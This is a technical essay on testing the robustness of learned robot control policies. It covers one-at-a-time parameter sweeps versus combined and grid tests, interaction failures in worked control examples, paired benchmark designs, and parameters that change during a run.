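Corner tests can also be too harsh. *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (2026) found that the theoretical worst case might miss a required phase margin, but noted that this case could be unlikely in practice because so many parameters are uncertain. If six errors are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, the chance that all six lie in the outermost tenth on either side of nominal is one in a million. But errors can share a cause. A heavy payload, for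 example, can raise several masses and inertias at once, which makes some corners far more likely than they would be if the errors were independent.

### The inscribed-sphere argument

Other fields also use one-at-a-time tests, mainly to find out which inputs of a climate, economic or engineering model affect its output. Saltelli and Annoni offered a geometric argument against this practice in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, restate it for a cube of side 1 with the nominal point at its centre. Moving one input by up to ½ in either direction reaches the centres of the faces but never the corners. All the test points therefore lie in the sphere that just fits inside the cube, and as the number of inputs grows, this sphere fills a rapidly shrinking share of the cube:

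| Number of parameters | Inscribed sphere, share of box | Convex hull of sweep endpoints, share of box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | 52% | 17% |
| 6 | 8.1% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.00003% |

Saltelli and colleagues conclude that varying ten inputs one at a time leaves more than 99.75 per cent of the input space unexplored. Saltelli (2016) called this "total blindness" about what a model does when all its inputs can vary freely.

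The sphere contains all the test points, but that doesn't imply that the policy passes throughout it. If the passing set is convex, the policy must pass everywhere in the hull. The hull lies inside the sphere and is much smaller, so the sphere is a generous estimate of what a sweep covers.

The argument shows that a sweep stays far from plants on which many parameters differ from their nominal values at once, and that such plants make up most of a high-dimensional box. However, the figure of 99.75 per cent is not a probability of failure, and the remaining 0.25 per cent is not a tested volume. Saltelli and colleagues point out that the sweep points lie on a "hypercross", a set of lines through the centre, which has no volume. Any finite set of points, including a full grid, also has no volume. Nor does a large containing region guarantee a thorough test. For example, the 64 corners of a six-parameter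 box span the entire box, but none lies in its interior.

### Failures between grid points

Neither a sweep nor a corner test gives any information about untested plants unless we assume something about the return function. For any finite set of plants, some return function passes on all of them and fails everywhere else. Even a full grid leaves gaps between its points, and so does a sweep along a single parameter.

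A policy can fail over a range narrower than the spacing between test points, as results from Tanabe and colleagues show. They trained ten policies by domain randomization to balance a pole whose mass ranged from 1 to 31, then tested each at ten equally spaced masses. Out of a possible 1,000 per episode, the policies averaged 932 over the ten masses but only 318 at the worst one. The average loss of 68 adds up to 680 over ten masses, and the loss at the worst mass was 682, so within rounding, almost all of each policy's loss came from a single mass. The published curve shows this weakness at the light end. The first two tested masses were 1 and about 4.3, so the limit of safe operation could be anywhere between them. A tester who had used the midpoints of ten equal intervals would have started at 2.5 and might have found no failure.

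To rule out such gaps, the tester needs a limit on how fast the return can change. Rescale each parameter so that its range runs from 0 to 1, and suppose the return changes by at most L·δ when no parameter moves by more than δ. A tested plant whose return is s above the pass mark then guarantees a pass on every plant within s/L of it in each parameter. Covering the whole box takes

⌈L/(2s)⌉^d

points, where the brackets mean rounding up.

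Suppose every tested cart-pole earns 500 and the pass mark is 400, so s = 100. If the return cannot fall from 500 to 0 in less than the full range of a parameter, then L = 500 and three values per parameter are enough. Six parameters then need 3⁶ = 729 points. If the return can fall that far within a tenth of the range, L is 5,000 and each parameter needs 25 values, or about 244 million points in total. Exponential growth is unavoidable in a test of this kind because, as *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) explains, dividing a high-dimensional cube into small cubes of fixed volume takes exponentially many small cubes. The grid of 1,771,561 points guarantees a pass only up to L = 2,000.

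Under this assumption, the sweeps cover more of the box than the corners do. With L = 500 and the nominal plant in the middle of the box, a controller that passes at one point must also pass wherever every parameter is within 0.2 of its value at that point. The 61 sweep points then cover 4.1 per cent of the box, and the 64 corners cover 0.41 per cent, because most of the region around each corner lies outside the box. Coverage depends on the assumption as well as the test points, since under convexity the sweeps covered only 0.14 per cent of the box and the corners covered all of it.

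However, L is usually unknown for a learned policy. The steepest slope on the sweep curves gives only a lower limit on L, since the return may fall faster between the tested values or in directions that weren't swept. Physical effects can also be sharp. Bates and colleagues ran into this when they checked stability at a grid of frequencies. The flexing of an aircraft's structure can produce high, narrow peaks of sensitivity between grid frequencies, and adding more frequencies required more computation without guaranteeing a more accurate result.

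### What one-at-a-time sweeps are good for

Sweeps are still useful because a clear failure at one sweep point disproves any claim of robustness over a set that contains that plant, without any assumption about the other plants. A sweep takes 6,100 episodes for six parameters, so it makes sense to look for such failures before running a larger test.

Sweeps are also easy to interpret. Saltelli and colleagues argue against relying on them, but list several reasons why modellers keep using them. The nominal point is familiar, and when only one input changes, it must be the cause of any change in the output. Changing many inputs at once is also more likely to crash the model. They count this in favour of broader tests, because the crashes reveal bugs. But a sweep can reveal bugs too. If doubling the pole mass has no effect on the return, the tester should check that the simulator actually uses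 the new value.

Close to nominal, a sweep can show which parameter matters most. If the return is smooth, its change under small errors Δ₁, …, Δ_d is approximately

Σ_i (∂J/∂θ_i)·Δ_i,

and each slope in this sum can be read from one sweep curve. An engineer can use the slopes to decide which parameter to measure more accurately on the real machine. Interactions enter only through products such as Δ₁Δ₂, which are much smaller when the errors are small.

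This reasoning weakens when the curves are flat at nominal, as they often are for a policy that already earns the maximum return. The slopes are then close to zero, and the product terms matter as much as the curvature of the individual curves. For six parameters, the second-order terms have 21 coefficients, and the sweeps measure only the six curvatures, not the 15 pairwise interactions. Testing every pair of parameters on its own 11-by-11 grid would take 1,561 points in total, including the original 61. This is many more points than the sweeps use but far fewer than the full grid, and it still leaves out every plant on which three or more parameters change.

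A flat curve does not justify dropping a parameter from later tests, because the parameter may matter only when another one has changed. One remedy is the method of Morris, which repeats the one-at-a-time changes from several starting points across the parameter space. Saltelli and colleagues therefore class it as a global method, even though each step still changes a single parameter.

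## How can a controller pass each test alone and fail the combination?

Two control loops simple enough to solve by hand show how changes that are harmless in separate sweeps can cause failure when combined.

### Gain and delay

Suppose a controller drives a quantity x towards zero at a speed proportional to its latest measurement, which is τ seconds old:

x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ).

The gain k sets how strongly the controller reacts. Without a delay, x decays smoothly. With a delay, the controller still acts on an old measurement when x reaches zero, so it keeps pushing and x overshoots. If the gain or the delay is large enough, each swing is bigger than the last.

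On the border between shrinking and growing swings, x oscillates with a constant size, so x(t) = cos(ωt) must solve the equation for some frequency ω. Substituting it gives

ω·sin(ωt) = k·cos(ωt − ωτ).

The shortest delay for which both sides agree at all times has ωτ = π/2, which turns the cosine into a sine, and ω = k. The limit is therefore kτ = π/2, or about 1.571, and the loop is stable whenever kτ lies between 0 and this value. Take a loop with k = 5 per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds:

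| Change | k | τ (seconds) | kτ | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | stable |
| Gain tripled | 15 | 0.10 | 1.50 | stable |
| Delay tripled | 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 | stable |
| Both raised by 80 per cent | 9 | 0.18 | 1.62 | unstable |
| Delay quadrupled | 5 | 0.40 | 2.00 | unstable |
| Delay quadrupled, gain halved | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | stable |

Either parameter alone can grow by a factor of just over 3.1, but if both grow together, each can grow by a factor of only 1.77. The gain of a real loop is a product of several quantities, such as motor strength and sensor scale, divided by a mass or an inertia. If six factors multiply in this way and all shift in the harmful direction, this loop tolerates an increase of only 21 per cent in each.

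The tester could not have predicted this failure by adding up the separate effects. An 80 per cent increase in the gain raises kτ by 0.4, and so does an 80 per cent increase in the delay. Adding both to the original 0.5 gives 1.3, which is below the limit. The actual value is 1.62. The extra 0.32 is the interaction between the two changes, since the longer delay multiplies a gain that has also grown.

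The loop also violates the convexity assumption from the previous section. The midpoint between "gain tripled" and "delay tripled" is a loop with both doubled. A convex set of passing plants would contain this midpoint, but its kτ is 2, so it is unstable.

### A spinning satellite

In the first loop, a sweep at least shows the margin shrinking as either parameter grows. A well-known example by the control theorists Kemin Zhou and John Doyle gives no such warning. A satellite spins about one axis, and two actuators control its rotation rates x₁ and x₂ about the other two. The spin couples these rates:

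x₁′ = 10x₂ + u₁,  x₂′ = −10x₁ + u₂.

The controller sends the commands −(x₁ + 10x₂) and −(x₂ − 10x₁). If the actuators respond with relative gain errors δ₁ and δ₂, they multiply these commands by 1 + δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, and the closed loop becomes

x₁′ = −(1 + δ₁)x₁ − 10δ₁x₂,  x₂′ = 10δ₂x₁ − (1 + δ₂)x₂.

With exact gains, the commands cancel the coupling and both rates, x₁ and x₂, decay independently. An error in the first gain leaves some coupling from x₂ to x₁, but x₂ still decays undisturbed, so x₁ eventually decays too. The satellite therefore remains stable even if the first gain rises without limit or falls almost to zero. The same holds for the second gain.

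When both gains are wrong, each rate disturbs the other. The characteristic polynomial is

s² + (2 + δ₁ + δ₂)s + 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 101·δ₁δ₂,

and the loop is stable exactly when both coefficients after s² are positive. With one gain 10 per cent too high and the other 10 per cent too low, the last coefficient is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, so the loop is unstable. No sweep can reveal the term 101·δ₁δ₂, because one of its two factors is always zero in a sweep.

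The Hopper sweep varied motor gear from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal. Applying the same multipliers to the two satellite gains, one at a time, gives 16 altered plants, all stable. A grid adds 64 plants on which both gains are wrong. The 32 with errors in the same direction are stable, and the 32 with errors in opposite directions are unstable. A combined test that only raised both gains by 40 per cent would therefore find no failure.

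The failure is also easy to miss near the limit. A deviation takes more than two minutes to double at +10 and −10 per cent, compared with 0.7 seconds at +20 and −20 per cent.

Although both examples are linear and a neural-network policy is not, a smooth policy behaves almost linearly for small movements around a balance point, so it can fail in the same way there. This failure is plausible wherever a policy has learned to cancel one effect with another of nearly equal size, for example when one joint of an arm compensates for the motion of the next.

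### Mass and actuator strength

For robots, the most familiar combination is a heavy body with weak motors. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so raising the mass to 1.4 times nominal reduces the available acceleration to 1/1.4 = 0.71 of nominal. Weakening the motors to 0.6 times nominal strength reduces it to 0.6 of nominal, and both changes together reduce it to 0.6/1.4 = 0.43.

Suppose a cart-pole policy needs at most half of the available force to catch the pole on the nominal plant. If the cart and pole become heavier or the motor weaker, the pole leans further and the policy can respond with larger commands. It therefore passes both sweeps, possibly with the maximum return throughout. But both changes use up the same reserve of force, and at 0.43 none is left. On a grid with the nine Hopper values for each parameter, only two of the 64 combinations fall below one half, so the failures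 occupy a small corner of the grid, whereas the satellite's failures filled half of it.

Adding gravity can turn a difficult task into an impossible one. Consider a hopping robot that can push against the ground with three times its own weight. Subtracting its weight leaves an upward acceleration of 2g, where g is normal gravity. The following values are also in units of g:

| Change | Upward acceleration |
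|---|---|
| None | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Mass × 1.4 | 3/1.4 − 1 = 1.14 |
| Motor strength × 0.6 | 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Gravity × 1.4 | 3 − 1.4 = 1.6 |
| All three | 1.8/1.4 − 1.4 = −0.11 |

The robot can still jump with any one of the three changes, but with all three, no controller can get it off the ground. Failing the combined test would therefore be due to a limit of the machine rather than a weakness of the policy.

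Changes to two parameters can offset or amplify each other. A robot with 1.4 times the nominal mass and 1.4 times the nominal motor strength accelerates as fast as the nominal robot, although its joints and feet carry larger forces. With 0.6 times the mass and 1.4 times the strength, the same command produces 2.33 times the nominal acceleration. If the loop gain is proportional to the ratio of strength to mass, as k could be in the first example, the longest tolerable delay shrinks by the same factor.

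The tester therefore has to decide which pairings of parameter values are likely on the real machine. For example, a delivery robot carrying a heavy load on a nearly empty battery combines high mass with weak motors.

### Combined tests on Hopper and Pusher

Chen and colleagues added two combined tests to RobustRLlib. One uses Hopper, and the other uses Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal. They took the sets of factors from earlier projects that trained policies in simulation for use on real robots. All the factors for a task act in the same episode:

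| Task | Factor | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Friction of foot and links | 0.38 to 1.06 times nominal |
| Hopper | Link mass | 0.81 to 1.17 times nominal |
| Hopper | Motor gear | 0.84 to 1.14 times nominal |
| Hopper | Push on the torso | 119 newtons for 10 steps, every 625 steps |
| Hopper | Noise on the commands | standard deviation 0.06 |
| Hopper | Delay of the commands | 1 or 2 steps |
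| Pusher | Link mass | 0.03 to 32 times nominal |
| Pusher | Object mass | 0.11 to 3.8 times nominal |
| Pusher | Joint damping | 0.02 to 1,800 times nominal |
| Pusher | Motor gear | 0.18 to 5.7 times nominal |
| Pusher | Control period | random extra time at each step |
| Pusher | Measurement noise | 0.125 times each measurement's usual spread |
| Pusher | Goal position | moved by 0.25 metres |

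They tested the strongest online and offline robust methods from their main comparison. The online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, trains against an adversary that distorts the policy's measurements, and its policy has a memory of the last 100 steps. The offline method, RORL, learns from recorded data and penalises policies that react very differently to nearly identical measurements. Under the full combination, both scored below half their nominal scores and did worse than under any single source of change.

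This is good evidence that current robust methods perform badly under several changes at once, but it is not a clear case of a controller passing each test alone and failing the combination. Delay alone reduced Hopper's score by about two thirds, and the changes in dynamics reduced it by even more. The dynamics changes in each task combined four factors, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of mass from that of friction or motor strength.

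Some Pusher episodes may also be impossible for any controller. An arm with links at 32 times nominal mass and motors at 0.18 times nominal strength has less than 1 per cent of the nominal force-to-mass ratio.

The Hopper test has the opposite limitation. Its ranges for mass and motor gear are narrow, and even the worst pairing leaves 0.84/1.17 = 72 per cent of the nominal force-to-mass ratio. The simulator draws the two values independently on a logarithmic scale, so only about one episode in 100 combines a mass from the highest tenth of its range on that scale with a gear from the lowest tenth. A test of 20 episodes has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one such episode. The score therefore describes performance on typical combinations and gives little information about the most harmful ones.

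Chen and colleagues tested controllers for a drawer-opening robot arm using a design between a sweep and a fully combined test. Each of 14 conditions moves one parameter beyond its training range while the others vary at random within theirs. A parameter that matters only when another is also off-nominal can therefore affect the score. PPO with domain randomization and SPiDR-PPO, which also penalises uncertain safety outcomes, each opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes under these conditions. But the first policy never stayed within the limit on joint strain, while the second did so in 84 per cent of episodes, so in combined tests, too, a policy can succeed at the task without being safe.

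### A collapse from 70 per cent to 13

Two studies from 2026 compare single and combined changes more directly. Both test vision-language-action policies, and most of the changes are to camera images, objects, instructions or the robot's starting position. The studies are therefore a better guide to how to test combinations than to which combinations of mass or friction are dangerous.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) extends LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, with 42 kinds of change. None of them alters mass, inertia, friction, stiffness or damping. In the tests of combinations, five policies attempted eight tasks under 20 combinations of two or three changes. In three of these combinations, success collapsed for all five policies, although each policy had coped fairly well with the changes alone:

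| Success rate in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, per cent | Lowest of five policies | Highest of five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Altered opening size and position alone | 69.6 | 87.5 |
| Altered object colour or texture alone | 86.7 | 99.2 |
| Arm and gripper out of step alone | 69.6 | 83.8 |
| Altered table texture alone | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Opening and object appearance | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Opening, and arm and gripper out of step | 11.3 | 12.5 |
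| Opening, table texture, and arm and gripper out of step | 10.0 | 12.9 |

The paper measures the gap between the success rate under a combination and the rate under the worst of its single changes, and notes that a negative gap could come from independent failures adding up. The published rates are enough to check this for the first combination. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the five policies, failed in 30.4 per cent of runs with the altered opening and in 5.8 per cent with the altered appearance. Even if no starting situation failed both tests, 63.8 per cent would pass both, but only 12.5 per cent passed the combination. If the single and combined runs used the same settings, about half of all situations must have passed each test alone and failed the combination.

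The policies may not be the only cause. Their success rates with the altered opening alone differed by up to 18 points, yet all 15 scores in the three combinations lie between 9.2 and 12.9 per cent. A policy that always solved one of the eight tasks and always failed the other seven would score 12.5 per cent. All three combinations include the altered opening, and adding a new table texture to the second combination hardly changed the result. Perhaps applying the changes together made most of the tasks nearly impossible. The human checks covered 1,648 altered tasks, slightly fewer than the 1,680 produced by applying 42 single changes to 40 tasks, so they probably did not include the combinations. A demonstration by a person, or by a policy trained on these combinations, would show whether the tasks were still solvable.

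By contrast, success rose in another combination. When an object blocked the place where the robot had to put something down, the five policies succeeded in roughly 15 to 23 per cent of runs. Adding a disturbance to the robot's own state raised this to between 60.0 and 80.8 per cent. The disturbance probably didn't help the robot around the obstacle. The combined scores are close to those for the robot disturbance alone, 62.9 to 93.3 per cent, so the obstacle may have had little effect in the combined runs.

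Not every combination was harmful. Success stayed between 75.0 and 86.7 per cent when the object's appearance, the table texture and the lighting changed together. Some of the other low scores came from a single weakness. FastWAM reached only 5.8 per cent with degraded images and a reworded instruction, but it was already close to failure with degraded images alone.

Weakness on the individual tests does not explain why another policy, π0.5, failed so often when they were combined. It succeeded in 65.3 per cent of runs with a mid-task disturbance and in 94.2 per cent when the instruction was reworded during the run, but in only 17.5 per cent with both. It succeeded in 76.9 per cent of runs when the object's target location was shifted, but in 22.9 per cent when that shift was combined with the disturbance. Even if no starting situation failed both tests in a pair when they were run separately,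 59.5 per cent of starting situations would pass both in the first pair and 42.2 per cent in the second.

### Testing the same start alone and in combination

Success rates for separate conditions do not show which starting situations failed. Suppose a policy succeeds in 75 per cent of runs with a changed camera and in 75 per cent with changed lighting. The share of starts that pass both tests is 75 per cent if the same starts fail each time, but only 50 per cent if different starts fail. If the policy then succeeds in 60 per cent of runs with both changes, the combination could have caused new failures or removed some.

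*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) uses a paired design called LIBERO-CTRL to tell these cases apart. The design has 400 fixed configurations, ten for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks. Each configuration has one initial state and six changes: to the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the image quality, the execution of commands and the wording of the instruction. The policy runs seven times from this state, once with each change alone and once with all six together at the same values. The paper repeats this for six policies at three levels of severity.

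Only the changes to command execution resemble the dynamics parameters in a sweep. They include errors in gain and direction, a constant offset, lag, and noise. At the highest level, the gain error is 8.3 per cent if the whole change goes into gain, and the lag is 130 milliseconds if it all goes into lag.

Sawada and Kasahara then count two kinds of disagreement between the single and combined runs:

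- An emergent failure is a configuration that succeeds under each of the six changes alone but fails when all six act together.
- A compensated success is a configuration that fails under at least one change alone but succeeds when all six act together.

Raising both the gain and the delay by 80 per cent makes the loop with a delay unstable, although it tolerates either change alone, so this is an emergent failure. Quadrupling the delay alone would also make the loop unstable, but halving the gain at the same time keeps it stable, which is a compensated success.

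Let R_e and R_c be the shares of configurations with emergent failures and compensated successes. The success rate in the combined runs minus the share of configurations that pass all six single tests equals R_c − R_e. Two large effects can therefore cancel:

| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Total disagreement | Net change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, level 2 | 13.50% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 points |
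| UniVLA, level 1 | 16.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% | −4.0 points |
| VLA-JEPA, level 2 | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% | −11.0 points |

For UniVLA, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the net change includes zero (−10.00 to +2.25 points), yet 29.0 per cent of configurations had a different outcome in the combined run. That is the highest share among the cases without a clear net change. VLA-JEPA had the highest share overall, at 34.5 per cent, and the combination clearly reduced its success. At the mildest level, the same policy failed in only 13.0 per cent of combined runs, but three quarters of these failures were in configurations that had passed all six single tests.

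Three of the policies, including VLA-JEPA, choose their actions partly at random, so the same configuration can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the full test for these three with different random numbers, and the shares of emergent failures and compensated successes changed by less than 3 percentage points. However, chance alone could also produce stable shares. If every run had a 95 per cent chance of success regardless of the changes, all six single runs would succeed in only 74 per cent of configurations, and total disagreement would be about 29 per cent in every repetition, even though combining the changes had no effect.

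In this example, this kind of chance would produce about 25 per cent compensated successes and 4 per cent emergent failures. More generally, if the combination were only as hard as the hardest single change, compensated successes would on average be at least as frequent as emergent failures. VLA-JEPA had almost twice as many emergent failures as compensated successes, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for its result. Compensated successes are weaker evidence, since chance could produce many of them. Running each configuration several times would show whether the same ones change outcome each time.

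The measured disagreement also depends on how hard the tests are. PredVLA, the smallest of the six policies, almost always failed when the instruction had new wording. Its combined success rate was at most 1.2 per cent, and total disagreement never exceeded 1.25 per cent. Almost no configuration passed all six single tests, so very few could become emergent failures, and the low disagreement does not show that combinations are harmless to the policy.

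If the single-change runs already use matching starts, the paired design needs only one extra condition, which combines all six changes. But a failure in that condition doesn't show which of the changes caused it. Two or more of the six changes can be combined in 57 ways, and LIBERO-CTRL tests only one of them.

The same design would work for mass and motor strength. A tester could save the initial states and random numbers of a Hopper test, then run each start on the nominal plant, with each parameter changed alone and with both changed together. If the returns from one start are R₀, R₁, R₂ and R₁₂, the interaction is

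R₁₂ − R₁ − R₂ + R₀.

The interaction is zero when the two losses add. In the earlier cart-pole example, two changes that each lowered the return from 500 to 440 lowered it to 380 together. That is an emergent failure, but it was predictable from the two sweeps. A combined return of 150 would mean an interaction of −230, which neither sweep could have revealed.

Each physical parameter can be too high or too low, so two parameters have four combinations of direction, and six have 64. If both gains on the satellite were too high, every run would pass and there would be no emergent failures in the paired test. If one gain were 20 per cent too high and the other 20 per cent too low, the controller would pass both single tests from every start, but the satellite would become unstable in the combined test. A paired test must therefore include the harmful directions, which the tester has to derive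 from the physics or find by a search.

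## Does passing at every fixed value cover parameters that change during a run?

The satellite fails when one gain is 20 per cent too high and the other 20 per cent too low, but both errors stay the same for the whole run. Most sweeps also set the parameters before the episode and keep them fixed until it ends. For example, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) sweeps the mass, inertia, friction and motor torque of a simulated walking robot, each at 11 values from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal.

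Real machines change while they run. A robot picks up or drops a load, and its motors weaken as they heat up. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, point out that most learning methods nevertheless draw the parameters once per episode and hold them fixed. The term "time-varying" can also refer to changes that happen only between episodes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026), for example, keeps the plant fixed within each episode to simplify the notation.

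If the parameters change during a run, the return depends on their whole sequence θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_T. A fixed value is a constant sequence, so the worst return over all sequences of values in the uncertainty set Θ cannot be higher than the worst return over fixed values, and it can be much lower.

### Stable at every fixed value, unstable when alternating

Take two quantities that feed each other, with a parameter p between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly each one does so:

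x(t+1) = A(p)·x(t), where A(p) has the rows (0, 1.9p) and (1.9(1 − p), 0).

Written out, this is

x₁(t+1) = 1.9p·x₂(t),  x₂(t+1) = 1.9(1 − p)·x₁(t).

If p is fixed, two steps multiply each quantity by 1.9p · 1.9(1 − p) = 3.61·p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, this factor is at most 0.9025. Both quantities therefore decay to zero for every fixed p from 0 to 1, so even an infinitely fine sweep would find no failure.

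Now let p be 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. The first step sets x₂ to 1.9x₁, and the second sets x₁ to 1.9 times that, or 3.61 times its original value. If p keeps alternating, x₁ grows more than 600-fold in ten steps. In general, a step with value p followed by a step with value q multiplies x₁ by 3.61·q(1 − p):

| Value of p | Factor on x₁ every two steps |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 or at 1 | 0 |
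| Fixed at 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.9025 |
| Alternating between 0 and 1 | 3.61 |
| Alternating between 0.47 and 0.53 | 1.014 |
| Drawn at random from 0 to 1 at every step | 0.9025 on average |

A sweep would even be misleading about which values are dangerous. The loop settles fastest at p = 0 and p = 1, where both quantities reach exactly zero after two steps, yet alternating between these two values causes the fastest growth. Random changes would probably not reveal the problem either, because the failure depends on the order of the values. If p takes a new random value at every step, the average factor is 3.61 × ½ × ½ = 0.9025, and the state still decays to zero.

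A 2005 theorem by Garud Iyengar, quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), seems to contradict this example. The theorem compares two adversaries that choose the plant's dynamics. The first must make the same choice every time the plant returns to the same state and the policy takes the same action, while the second may choose differently each time. Against a policy that has no memory and does not change over time, the second adversary can do no more harm than the first.

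However, the first adversary may still choose different dynamics for different states. In the example, it could set p = 0 when x₂ is zero and p = 1 when x₁ is zero. This rule always makes the same choice in the same state, but starting from x₂ = 0, it produces the harmful alternation. A sweep uses one value of p in all states, so the theorem does not extend the sweep's results to changing parameters.

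A policy with memory can work out from its first few measurements which plant it is controlling and act accordingly. This can help it pass at every fixed value, but if the plant changes during the run, the policy may keep acting on an outdated estimate.

### How fast can a parameter change?

Few physical parameters could jump from one end of their range to the other at every control step. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* raises this objection using a pendulum. An unrestricted adversary could give the pendulum a new mass and length at each step, unrelated to the previous ones, whereas a real rod wears or stretches gradually. Policies trained against unrestricted changes tend to be overly cautious. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) cites avoiding this problem as an advantage of keeping parameters fixed within each training episode. In testing, failure under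 impossible changes is therefore weak evidence against a policy.

The paper's middle course is a rate limit. After rescaling each parameter so that its range runs from 0 to 1, the adversary may move the parameter vector ψ by at most L per step:

‖ψ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖ ≤ L.

For the two-quantity example, we can calculate exactly how strict this limit must be. If p changes by at most L between steps, the product q(1 − p) is largest at p = (1 − L)/2 and q = (1 + L)/2. The factor over two steps is then

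[0.95(1 + L)]²,

which is below 1 when L is less than 1/19, or about 0.053. If p can move by 5 per cent of its range per step, the state decays whatever p does. At 6 per cent, alternating between 0.47 and 0.53 is enough to double x₁ about every 100 steps.

Limiting how often p changes is less reliable. If p alternates between 0 and 1, staying at each value for two steps, the state reaches zero. But if p alternates between ⅓ and ⅔, staying at each for three steps, x₁ grows by 3 per cent every six steps.

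The right limit depends on the machine and the parameter. With L = 0.001 and a control step of 8 milliseconds, a parameter can cross its full range in eight seconds. Wear changes a parameter much more slowly than that, while a dropped load or a foot landing on ice changes one much faster. A realistic test might therefore let motor strength drift while the payload jumps once or twice per episode.

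The tester must also decide what the adversary knows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes three levels of information an adversary could use to choose the next dynamics. A schedule fixed in advance suits changes that do not depend on the robot's behaviour, such as the weather, but is less suited to motor heating, which is greatest when the motor works hardest.

### A slow adversary on five simulated robots

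*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* provides an early measurement of how much slow parameter changes harm trained policies. The experiment froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it for five million steps. The adversary observed the robot's state, the policy's action and the current parameters. It could change three physical parameters, each by at most 0.001 of its range per step (L = 0.001), so a parameter could cross its full range at most once in a 1,000-step episode.

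The same policies also ran on the grid of 1,000 fixed plants described earlier. These are the mean returns for HalfCheetah over ten training seeds:

| Training method | Worst fixed plant | Slow adversary | Average over fixed plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −546 | 1,808 | 2,351 |
| RARL | −212 | 382 | 207 |
| Domain randomization | 2,211 | 4,986 | 6,170 |
| M2TD3 | 2,032 | 3,671 | 4,001 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 3,287 | 6,516 | 8,468 |

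TC-M2TD3 is a version of M2TD3 whose training adversary obeys the same rate limit as the one in the test.

The same pattern held for all 12 training methods on all five robots in the paper. The return against the slow adversary was higher than the return on the worst fixed plant, and it was closer to the average return over fixed plants than to the worst.

This does not show that changing parameters are easier to handle than fixed ones, because an adversary that could start anywhere could choose the worst fixed plant and stay there. The likely explanation is that the learned adversary started at a different plant. In the paper's tests with preset schedules, each episode begins at a random parameter value. If the learned adversary began the same way, it would have needed 500 steps, half the episode, to move a parameter across half its range.

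The adversary may also have missed the worst sequence. The paper reports that the policies' returns levelled off while the adversaries trained, but this shows only that the adversaries had stopped improving. The worst fixed return is probably somewhat too low, because it is the lowest of 1,000 noisy averages.

A test with a slow adversary therefore cannot replace a test of fixed values. On Ant, a four-legged robot, TC-M2TD3 scored 7,181 against the slow adversary but −271 on the worst fixed plant. The choice of test also affects which method looks better. Domain randomization beat M2TD3 on all five robots against the slow adversary, but M2TD3 did better on the worst fixed plant for four of them. Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, but the gap between the two methods on Ant is large in both tests.

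The paper's main comparison uses the normalisation described earlier, which sets TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1 in each test. Averaged over the robots, domain randomization scores 1.47 against the slow adversary and 0.52 on the worst fixed plant, so it ranks above M2TD3 in the first test and below it in the second. The two scores cannot be compared with each other, because each test has its own zero and unit.

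The normalised scores also do not quite match the published returns. For the humanoid robot facing the slow adversary, the listed returns are 104,877 for TD3 and 102,839 for M2TD3. The paper divides by the absolute difference between the two, which would give M2TD3 a score of −1, but it reports 1. The unnormalised returns are therefore safer to compare. TC-M2TD3 had higher unnormalised returns than domain randomization on four of the five robots, though it had the advantage of training under the same rate limit.

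The paper also proves that slow changes can alter the robust return only gradually. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward function stays the same. If the next-state probabilities change by at most L_P per step, measured as the sum of absolute differences, the robust return changes by at most

γL_P/(1 − γ)²

per step. With the usual discount factor γ = 0.99, this is 9,900·L_P, while the return itself cannot exceed 100. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is informative only if L_P is below about 0.00001. In a simulator without randomness, any parameter change that moves the next state at all makes L_P equal to 2, so the theorem offers no practical guarantee for such a test.

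### Ramps and oscillations

The same paper tests preset schedules, which need no trained adversary but can do more harm than a slow one. On Hopper, TC-M2TD3 scored 2,757 on average over the fixed plants and 2,511 against the slow adversary, but only 1,413 under a schedule in which the parameters follow a cosine wave.

Part of this loss may come from which values the parameter passes through rather than how fast it changes. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls. A policy that falls at one tenth of the fixed values fails one tenth of the fixed tests, but an oscillating parameter can pass through those values in every episode. HalfCheetah's episodes do not end early, and the cosine schedule lowered TC-M2TD3's return there by a smaller share, from 8,468 to 6,797.

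Neither the slow adversaries nor the cosine schedule pushed any method's average return below its average at the worst fixed value. The experiments therefore show no clear case like the two-quantity example, in which a controller passes at every fixed value but fails when the value changes during a run.

RobustRLlib includes a more direct comparison for Hopper's motors. Chen and colleagues test three versions of a change in motor gear:

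- The gear stays at 0.8 times nominal for the whole episode.
- It falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.8 times nominal over 1,000 steps.
- It oscillates between 0.8 and 1.2 times nominal, with a period of 500 steps, or four seconds.

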